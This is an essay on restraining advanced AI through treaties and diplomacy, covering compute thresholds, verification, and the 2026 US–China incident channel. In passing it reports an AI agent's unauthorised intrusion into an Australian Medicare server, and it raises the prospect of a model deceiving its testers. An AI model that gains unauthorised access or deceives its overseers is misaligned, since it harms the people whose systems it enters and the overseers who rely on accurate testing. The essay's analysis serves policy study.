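*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed proposals for restraining AI development. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a declared site. Members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

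Training computation is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can check it against physical facts:

C = N × r × t

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, r the useful operations each performs per second, and t the time in seconds. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A thousand of them would therefore need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴, while 16 would need about five years. This is why the proposal can leave very small clusters alone, at least at first.

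Each method of verification covers only part of the problem.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each new chip and where it should be | Smuggled chips, older unregistered chips, and what any chip is computing |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present, how they are connected and what they have run | Undeclared sites and records that the operator has falsified |
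| Power monitoring | Large electrical loads and waste heat | Small sites, and the difference between training a model and serving customers |
| Network monitoring | Heavy traffic between chips, which is typical of training | The content of encrypted traffic, and training methods that need little communication |

A chip register is feasible because a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced chips. Inspectors could visit a random sample of registered owners and check serial numbers. The hardest part would be finding chips that companies bought before the register began.

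Checking what a chip has computed is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat a small part of it to see whether it produced the same fingerprint, without taking the model away. But the method works only if the chips' owner cannot tamper with them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose combining security features in chips with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the necessary equipment.

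Power monitoring is best at detecting the largest projects. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, with cooling and other equipment, draws about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A thousand H100s draw about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a thousand American homes, and could go unnoticed in a factory, but running them for little more than a month would be enough to break the proposed limit.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

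Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used. If that continued, a level of capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take about 10²³ after two years and 10²² after a little over four. Ten H100s can perform 10²² operations in a month. A cluster too small to require registration could by then train a model as capable as the largest that the treaty originally allowed, and somewhat bigger hidden clusters could train much more capable ones.

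If Gundlach is right about scale, small clusters would gain less, so the erosion might be slower. A ban on research would also slow the gains, but it is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can work out a better algorithm without a data centre. A limit on the original training run also misses later improvements, such as those from giving a model more time to compute each answer.

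The parties would therefore have to lower the thresholds regularly. If each reduction needed everyone's consent, a single government could block it. If a technical body could impose reductions, governments would have to accept limits they had not seen when they signed. Neither arrangement is attractive, but a fixed threshold would give governments false confidence after a few years.

### Must the common interest come first?

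A government may not want a treaty even if compliance can be verified well. In *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), Bull treated arms control as cooperation between states that remain rivals but already share some interests, as the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in avoiding an accidental nuclear war. He criticized disarmament schemes that neglected the political conditions for agreement. By this standard a ban on large training runs is premature, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.

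But a treaty can also help create the interest that sustains it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical companies stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, so their trade association campaigned for ratification, even though it meant inspections of their plants. The Senate approved the convention in 1997. An AI treaty could give companies a similar reason to support it if members sold advanced chips only to registered sites in member countries. This incentive would weaken as China learned to make better chips.

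Law can also change states' interests slowly. Wilson describes an argument by Alan James, another member of the school, that states will accept a vague principle because it leaves them ample room for excuses. Once the principle is law, others can judge these states by it, and the states gradually adjust their conduct to avoid criticism. James traced the abolition of the slave trade and the loss of colonialism's legitimacy to vague principles of this kind. The difficulty for AI is that this process can take decades. European powers condemned the slave trade at the Congress of Vienna in 1815, but slave ships were still crossing the Atlantic in the 1860s.

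A common interest can also disappear. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. A government that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI might likewise leave a treaty limiting AI training.

Bull's argument is therefore strongest for the first agreement. The United States and China have directly opposed interests over which of them dominates, but both would suffer from a severe loss of control over AI. Accident notification and a chip register would be much smaller commitments than a ban on large training runs, and the register would let each government test whether it could detect violations of a stricter treaty.

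## What has diplomacy achieved on AI from 2023 to 2026?

Between 2023 and 2026, diplomacy did much more to keep governments talking about AI than to change how anyone develops it. Its most important result was an agreement between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, made in Washington in September 2026, to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. By early December, neither government was known to have defined what counts as an incident. Some less prominent results did change conduct. For example, after a summit in Seoul in 2024, several companies published safety rules they had not had before.

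### What diplomats do

In *The Anarchical Society*, Bull gave diplomacy five functions. Diplomats carry messages between governments, negotiate agreements, gather information about foreign countries and reduce friction. They also symbolise the society of states, because their presence in every capital shows that governments accept some common rules. Communication is the most basic function, because governments that could not exchange messages could hardly form a society. Rulers protected one another's messengers long before they had permanent embassies.

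In Bull's account, negotiation can succeed only where the parties' interests overlap and both sides see that they do. The diplomat's skill lies in finding the overlap. Friction can arise even between governments whose interests barely conflict, because they may misread or offend one another. A good diplomat reduces it by choosing words carefully and showing that what he wants would also suit the other side.

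Bull also noticed that resident ambassadors were losing much of their work to ministers, specialists and large conferences. Most AI diplomacy takes this newer form. For example, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, leads the American side in the talks with China.

### Opening a line between Washington and Beijing

A government that finds foreign AI agents in its power grid needs a contact on the other side who knows what happened and whom it has some reason to believe. Before 2026 the United States and China had no such contact for AI. Their officials first met formally on the subject in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to hold talks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

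The talks revived after Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) noted that both governments worried about misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, a common interest despite their rivalry. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

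China's commerce ministry later described this meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place within the eighth round of their trade consultations. Negotiating about AI alongside tariffs gets it the attention of very senior officials, such as He Lifeng, a vice-premier, who leads for China. But it also ties AI safety to a trade relationship that sometimes breaks down, and neither He nor Bessent specializes in AI.

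### Two accounts of one agreement

Trump and Xi approved the plan at the White House a few days later, and each government published its own account. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the fact sheet that the White House released late on 25 September. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

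| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Warnings | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | by November | in November |
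| What to call the technology | both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | keeps "AI" |

The two governments' wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated it together. The only real disagreement is over what to call AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted the term. According to Reuters, Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which politely avoids adopting it. Three days after the fact sheet appeared, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, again spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

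This quarrel is mostly trivial. The White House plainly uses SI as a synonym for AI, but in the sense researchers usually give the term, no existing system could cause an SI incident. The fact sheet also leaves the meaning of "incident" open, so an official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing report could still exploit the ambiguity.

The governments also describe the purpose of the talks differently. Guo places the talks within a system of global AI governance centred on the United Nations, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump, by contrast, expressed reluctance in Washington to add new guardrails, and in Shenzhen two months later he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The overlap of interests that Bull thought necessary therefore covers warnings about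 accidents and perhaps methods of testing, but not common rules for developers.

### What the channel lacks

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement's wording defines the event and sets a threshold for reporting it.

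The AI agreement does neither. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

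OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare server would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many reports of events that hurt nobody, since companies constantly probe one another's networks. A high threshold would suppress the early warnings governments could learn most from. Neither would cover a model that deceived its testers inside a Californian laboratory without affecting anything in China, though such deception might be the best available sign of a coming loss of control. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Her distinction would help because a government might report its companies' accidents but will never report its own attacks.

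A government also cannot pass on what it does not know. Triolo points out that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic systems that oblige the major developers to report serious incidents. The Medicare case shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the agent had entered a Chinese government server on 19 June instead of an Australian one, and that everything else had happened as it did:

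- OpenAI's security team would have documented the intrusion by 12 August, up to 54 days later.
- OpenAI would have told the agency concerned after another 29 days, on 10 September.
- The head of government's office would have heard nine days after that.

A perfect channel between the two governments could have saved most of the last nine days but none of the 83 before them. Washington would have had to require OpenAI to report what it already knew to shorten the 29 days, and OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely to shorten the 54. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, normally within 15 days. But that office does not run the channel to Beijing, and an intrusion of this kind might not qualify because the state's definition of such incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic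 risks.

A warning has to be believable as well as prompt. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who considers a hotline a step in the right direction, asks how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. A credible message would therefore have to include something an attacker would be reluctant to supply, such as the agents' activity logs or immediate help in shutting them down. Companies will resist handing over logs that reveal how their systems work, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. He also expects it to need dedicated technical staff.

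Finally, a channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Beijing has often treated military contacts as a favour that it can withdraw to show displeasure. If it treated the AI channel the same way, the channel would be most likely to fail during a crisis.

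### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the new dialogue held its own meeting.

Bessent had set out his aims in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. More than six weeks after the summit, he still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

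The Shenzhen meeting produced friendly statements but few details. In its readout, China promised closer cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Neither government is known to have announced that the channel was working. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules rather than the globalist rules he opposes, but he is not reported to have named any.

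The main claim of progress concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch a campaign. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on volny.centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

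China has not confirmed either version in public. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Czech report notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the meeting, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

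Biden and Xi had made a narrower but firmer statement when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither government offered a way to verify it, and neither was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine, so the statement probably changed no one's plans. But unlike the Shenzhen understanding, it gives later officials on both sides agreed wording to build on.

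It is uncertain how many times the dialogue has met. China's commerce ministry had counted September's talks as the first meeting. But on 8 October, when a journalist asked the foreign ministry when the first meeting would be, a spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the department in charge, as 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports. In November, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news site, gave the 27th as the date of the next session but named no official who had confirmed it. By early December, neither government was known to have confirmed that this session took place. If the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counts as the exchange promised for November, they kept the promise, but no evidence has appeared of the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected.

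### What the summits negotiated

Outside the bilateral talks, negotiators worked mainly through four international summits. A successful negotiation would commit the governments or companies that build frontier AI to do something they would not otherwise do.

| Summit | Who signed | Who held back | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | China, from a separate plan for governments to test models before release | to cooperate on risks from frontier AI, including catastrophic ones |
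| Seoul, May 2024 | ten countries and the European Union at leaders' level; 27 countries and the European Union at ministers' level; 16 companies | China, from the ministers' statement | governments: to identify severe risks together; companies: to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | about 60 countries, including China and India | the United States and Britain | to make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
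| New Delhi, February 2026 | more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | no major AI power | to widen access to AI and cooperate voluntarily |

At Bletchley, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, signed the same warning about catastrophic harm, only a year after the United States had begun to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The warning did not oblige either of them to act. The United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris, where Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason. It complained that the text did not address national security enough and lacked practical clarity on global governance. The United States signed in New Delhi, but its delegate, Michael Kratsios, said there that the country totally rejected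 global governance of AI.

As more countries signed, the texts included less about severe risks. Most governments have no frontier developers to restrain and would rather discuss how their citizens can use the technology. They are right to want a say, but a statement that the US government can sign while rejecting global governance altogether will not restrain American developers.

The companies' promises in Seoul had more effect. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI from China, promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit explaining which risks they considered intolerable and what they would do about them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such documents. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in the days around the Paris summit, so the deadline evidently mattered, although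 some signatories missed it. A published framework gives staff, journalists and regulators something to hold a company to, but it is a weak restraint because each company sets its own limits and may later change them.

### What governments tell one another

Bull observed that governments conceal information as well as seek it. Diplomacy on AI would succeed if governments learned enough about one another's most capable systems, and about what had gone wrong with them, to stop assuming the worst. They could share this without revealing how to build the systems.

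Specialised testing bodies have the best record here. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the European Commission's AI office met in San Francisco as an international network, without China. That autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. They got round most of the safeguards they tested on the Anthropic model. In July 2025 the American body found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

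In these cases government testers found faults and a company corrected them. No summit declaration has produced such a result. The governments might have set up testing bodies without any diplomacy, since Britain had formed a taskforce for the purpose months before Bletchley. But joint tests between countries depend on agreements to share methods and results. The testing is limited because companies grant access voluntarily, and because the network consists largely of friendly countries that had little reason to fear one another's models. Both governments have also dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

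The prospects are better for scientific knowledge that nobody needs to hide. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned an international report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. About a hundred experts contributed, and roughly thirty governments, including China's, nominated advisers. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a similar body with a wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss the panel's findings, and scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026.

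The panel will summarise published research but will not inspect laboratories, and its mandate excludes military uses. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, has therefore rejected the only scientific body on AI that represents nearly everyone. The panel may still be useful to smaller governments, which have few experts of their own and otherwise rely on what the companies tell them.

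On 23 September 2026, some of those companies spoke to governments directly when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council. AP reported that they warned AI could be a risk to all. The Council's members presumably learned something from hearing this from the people who build the systems, but a briefing doesn't oblige anyone to act, and the United States and China can each veto any Council measure.

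None of these arrangements covers what Washington and Beijing most need to know about each other's models. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would begin to fill that gap. Each side could, for example, describe how it checks whether a model deceives its testers, without disclosing how its own models perform.

### Keeping the quarrels apart

Diplomats cannot remove the rivalry over AI, but they can keep one dispute from ending all talks, and in autumn 2026 they largely did. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still received Trump. According to Bessent, the two leaders did not discuss the spying allegations then surrounding Nvidia, which Beijing had called groundless. Also on 16 November, 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reported that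 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries, complained about closed and exclusive "small circles". She added that the two sides remained in contact about the summit.

Military contacts also continued. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. From 18 to 20 November, while the leaders were in Shenzhen, officers met in Shanghai under a maritime agreement to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces at sea and in the air. China cancelled a meeting under the same agreement in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. A memorandum on preventing accidents is still unfinished, partly because American officials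 disagree about it.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was trying to strangle China or change its regime, though he insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. This is the kind of reassurance Bull had in mind. Beijing surely sees the chip controls as better evidence of American intentions than anything Colby says, but public reassurance makes it easier for Chinese officials to argue at home for continuing to talk.

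The calm may not last. It depends heavily on Trump and Xi, and Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as they were in charge. The trade truce that surrounds the AI talks has a deadline in January. Chan thinks Trump is comfortable approving these discussions because he is confident that America is ahead. If so, he or a successor might end them if China caught up. A Chinese government that believed it was falling hopelessly behind would also have reasons to leave.

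Keeping disputes separate also limits what talks can achieve. Bessent got his alert system discussed partly by leaving chips out, which was sensible for a first agreement, but talks that never cover chips cannot limit AI development.

### Do talks lend cover to a race?

Critics can say that this diplomacy makes the race look responsible, while leaders sign short statements about human control and then speed up their own programmes. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent himself argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On the critics' view, the summits are worse than useless because they persuade the public that somebody is dealing with the danger.

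Bull would have accepted most of the facts but disputed the conclusion. He held that diplomacy has a symbolic function even when it produces no agreement. Governments of every culture and ideology had adopted diplomatic procedures that developed in Europe, some of them archaic and odd, and he saw this as one of the few visible signs that states everywhere accepted the idea of an international society. When the United States and China meet as equals to discuss AI, each acknowledges that the other has a legitimate interest in what it builds.

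Other governments are following their example. 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* reports that China and Australia agreed in November 2026 to set up their own AI dialogue, only weeks after Australia had dealt with the Medicare breach. China and the Netherlands jointly backed a role for the United Nations in governing military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Both steps treat AI as a proper subject for relations between states, which hardly any government did before 2023, but neither restrains a developer.

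Symbolic statements can also have practical effects later. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was not legally binding but included a passage on human rights. Within two years dissidents in Moscow and Prague were using the passage to hold their governments to account, and Western diplomats raised it at every follow-up meeting. Many Western critics had thought the conference merely made Soviet control of Eastern Europe respectable. The Bletchley and Lima texts could be used in the same way if a government later denied that AI might be catastrophic or that people must control nuclear weapons.

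A historical precedent also supports the critics. Germany was secretly rearming while it took part in the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, and it walked out the following year when the talks no longer suited it. Until then, other governments had kept hoping for an agreement. Talks do harm when they delay something better. The American talks with China probably delayed little, since Trump objected to binding rules well before he met Xi in Shenzhen. They would do more harm if Washington began to cite its channel to Beijing as a reason not to make American companies report their incidents.

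## Could the great powers manage AI risk together?

The United States and China could jointly reduce some of the risk from AI, especially the risk that an accident starts a war between them. They would find it much harder to decide which systems everyone else may build, because other states would want something in return that neither government has offered. Bull expected great powers to accept special duties in return for special rights. In 2026 Washington and Beijing mostly claimed great-power status but were vague about the duties they would accept.

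### Strength and recognition

Bull (1977), in *The Great Powers and International Order*, held that a great power must have at least one peer and be in the front rank militarily. Other states, and its own leaders and people, must also recognise that it has special rights and duties. It has a right to a say in any question that affects the peace of the whole system, and a duty to adjust its own policies for the sake of order. Bull did not count Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany as great powers in the full sense because they had the military strength but did not accept the duties.

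The idea that great powers should manage the rest took shape after Napoleon's defeat. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, saw the advantage of politely consulting smaller states at a congress while the victors kept "the power by concert and management" in their own hands (quoted by Alexander Astrov in an essay for E-International Relations). In 1945 the founders of the United Nations wrote a similar arrangement into law, giving five states permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto. *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* (Bisley, 2012) describes how a group led by Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, tried and failed to limit the veto. Without the veto, the US Senate would have rejected the whole organisation.

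Recognised great-power rank does not match strength in AI. Britain, France and Russia have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, but nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. Bessent was describing strength when he ranked the United States and China as the first and second AI powers. No international body has given the two countries a special right to make decisions about AI, and neither has formally asked for one.

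### Six things great powers can do

*The Anarchical Society* lists six roles for great powers, three in their relations with one another and three in their relations with everyone else. Bull meant these as ways great powers can contribute to order, and did not claim that they always do or always should. Hoffmann considers Bull more pessimistic than the realists because he treated folly and miscalculation as normal possibilities in foreign policy.

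To preserve the general balance of power, Washington and Beijing would each have to leave the other able to refuse its demands. The United States would need to set and announce a limit on its chip controls. China would have to accept being somewhat behind. Both would have to give up hope of a decisive lead, and neither has done so.

Controlling crises requires both the incident channel that Trump and Xi approved in September 2026 and rules for the hours after a warning. Each government could promise to shut down any AI agents it cannot account for and to hold back retaliation while technical staff compare records.

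Great powers can also limit wars, including wars between other states. In October 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored a ceasefire resolution during the Arab–Israeli war, although each was arming one side. The equivalent for AI would include an understanding about data centres in third countries. American and Chinese companies both own data centres abroad, and the Iranian attacks on Amazon's showed that they can become targets in a regional war. The two governments could agree not to treat damage to a company's foreign data centre as an attack on the company's home country.

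Local preponderance is the power a strong state has over its weaker neighbours or clients. Bull thought it could serve order even when it was unjust. Garret Wilson (1999), in his notes on *The Anarchical Society*, cites Bull's example of Eastern Europe, where Soviet control kept territorial disputes such as the one between Hungary and Romania from surfacing. The United States could similarly refuse chips to any country that would not stop a reckless AI project, and China could do the same to countries that rely on its equipment. Washington already uses this kind of power over data centres in Southeast Asia, but it does so to keep computing power from China, whatever the computing is for.

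Spheres of influence are harder to apply. In October 1944 Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin divided influence in the Balkans by writing percentages for each country on a sheet of paper. Influence over AI can't be divided by country, since one hospital can use both an American and a Chinese model, and anybody can download an open-weight one. Spheres would have to be based on suppliers, with each government answering for the chips and models its companies sell abroad and no longer trying to win over the other's customers. The United States has done the opposite since July 2025, when Trump ordered officials to promote complete packages of American AI overseas so that fewer countries would depend on its adversaries' technology.

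Finally, great powers can act in concert. For AI, they would agree on limits for dangerous systems and enforce them on other states as well as on themselves. When only two powers do this, it is called a condominium, or joint rule. Bull took the distinction between concert and condominium from Carsten Holbraad, a scholar of great-power cooperation.

Astrov complains that Bull never makes clear what "management" adds to his theory. Between great powers, management looks much like the balance of power, and towards weaker states it looks like the use of superior strength. The complaint is fair, but the idea of duty suggests a way to distinguish management from the use of strength. If Washington stops a Malaysian data centre from serving Chinese customers, it is using its strength for its own benefit. It would be managing if it also held companies in California to the safety conditions it set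 for Malaysia.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest precedent, because two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, drafted it together and then asked all other states to sign. They presented identical drafts in Geneva in August 1967, during the Vietnam War.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and let international inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs.

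In return, the nuclear powers promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. They also agreed not to help anyone else get the bomb. Some states received protection as well, mostly outside the treaty. The American alliance probably mattered more to West Germany and Japan than anything in the treaty itself.

As a restraint on the spread of weapons, the bargain has done well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. But many of the states that kept their promise resent the treaty, for several reasons:

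- The cut-off date makes the privilege permanent for five countries, however the world changes.
- The promise to disarm has no deadline. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026.
- Inspections are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. The five let inspectors into some civilian sites voluntarily.
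- In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology, at American urging, opened civil trade with India, which had tested bombs and never joined. Countries that had given up the bomb saw an outsider get much of their reward.
- The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states lost their best chance to make renewal depend on disarmament.

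### A two-power agreement on AI

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed to restrict AI systems that can attack computer networks without human help, design dangerous pathogens or carry out AI research autonomously. Only licensed laboratories could train models likely to have these capabilities. The two governments would sell advanced chips only to data centres that accepted inspection, and would forbid developers to publish the parameters of a restricted model. Other states would promise not to build such models or shelter companies that did.

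Their governments would probably ask for more than the nuclear powers promised in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, given what became of those promises.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two-power agreement on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Others would give up | nuclear weapons | building restricted models |
| Others would accept | inspection of nuclear material | inspection of large data centres |
| Access in return | help with civil nuclear technology | a supply of capable models that no government can cut off during a quarrel |
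| Protection in return | alliances, and a Security Council statement on helping victims of nuclear attack | early warning of incidents, and prompt access to AI tools for defending networks |
| Restraint by the privileged | negotiations on disarmament, without a deadline | limits and inspections for American and Chinese laboratories from the first day |

Countries would want more in return for accepting limits on AI than they did for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because the restricted capability is useful for much more than weapons. A country can generate nuclear electricity without owning a bomb, and inspectors can measure how far it has enriched its uranium. AI has no such clear line between safe and dangerous capabilities. A model that finds flaws in software can be used to protect a bank or to rob it, and a country without the best models might fall behind in medicine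 and engineering as well as in weapons.

Access would also carry a risk, since a government could use a restricted model's outputs to train a model of its own, much as India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The suppliers would therefore want to monitor how customers used their models, but few governments would want Washington or Beijing to see what their ministries were asking.

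The most important difference is that an AI agreement would have to start with restraint by the United States and China, whereas the nuclear powers could postpone their promise to disarm. The spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous mainly because more governments would have them, so a treaty could do some good even if the five nuclear powers never disarmed. Loss of control over AI is most likely to begin in the most advanced laboratories, which are American and Chinese. An agreement that stopped Brazil or France from building frontier AI but let OpenAI and DeepSeek continue as before would leave most of that danger in place.

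### When do other states acquiesce?

Bull thought that great powers could manage international society only while other states broadly accepted their role. This acceptance may be reluctant. Bisley explains that smaller states put up with unequal treatment partly because they have no choice and partly because they benefit from the order it supports. To keep their acquiescence, in Bull's view, great powers have to do four things:

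1. They must not formalise the full extent of their special position.
2. They must avoid conspicuously disorderly conduct of their own.
3. They must satisfy some of the demands for just change, or at least appear to be trying. Bull counted the non-nuclear states' demand for disarmament among these.
4. They must accommodate secondary powers whose cooperation they need.

Wilson finds it paradoxical that stating the inequality between states openly should undermine order, since Bull also argued that this inequality contributes to order. But a government can accept inequality in practice even if it could not defend it at home as a principle. The Security Council veto is a formal privilege, and it has caused resentment since 1945. There would be much more resentment if the Charter also said that the five permanent members may generally ignore the Council when it suits them.

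In "The Great Irresponsibles?" (1980), Bull argued that the two superpowers no longer met the requirements of their role. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A few days later President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a treaty limiting strategic weapons, and the Senate never approved it. During the détente of the early 1970s each government had at least limited its own forces and treated the other as a partner in avoiding war. By 1980 they still had the strength of great powers, but other states had less reason to trust them with special rights. *Bull's Political Vision* likewise emphasizes that great powers can undermine order as well as sustain it.

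### Washington and Beijing in 2026

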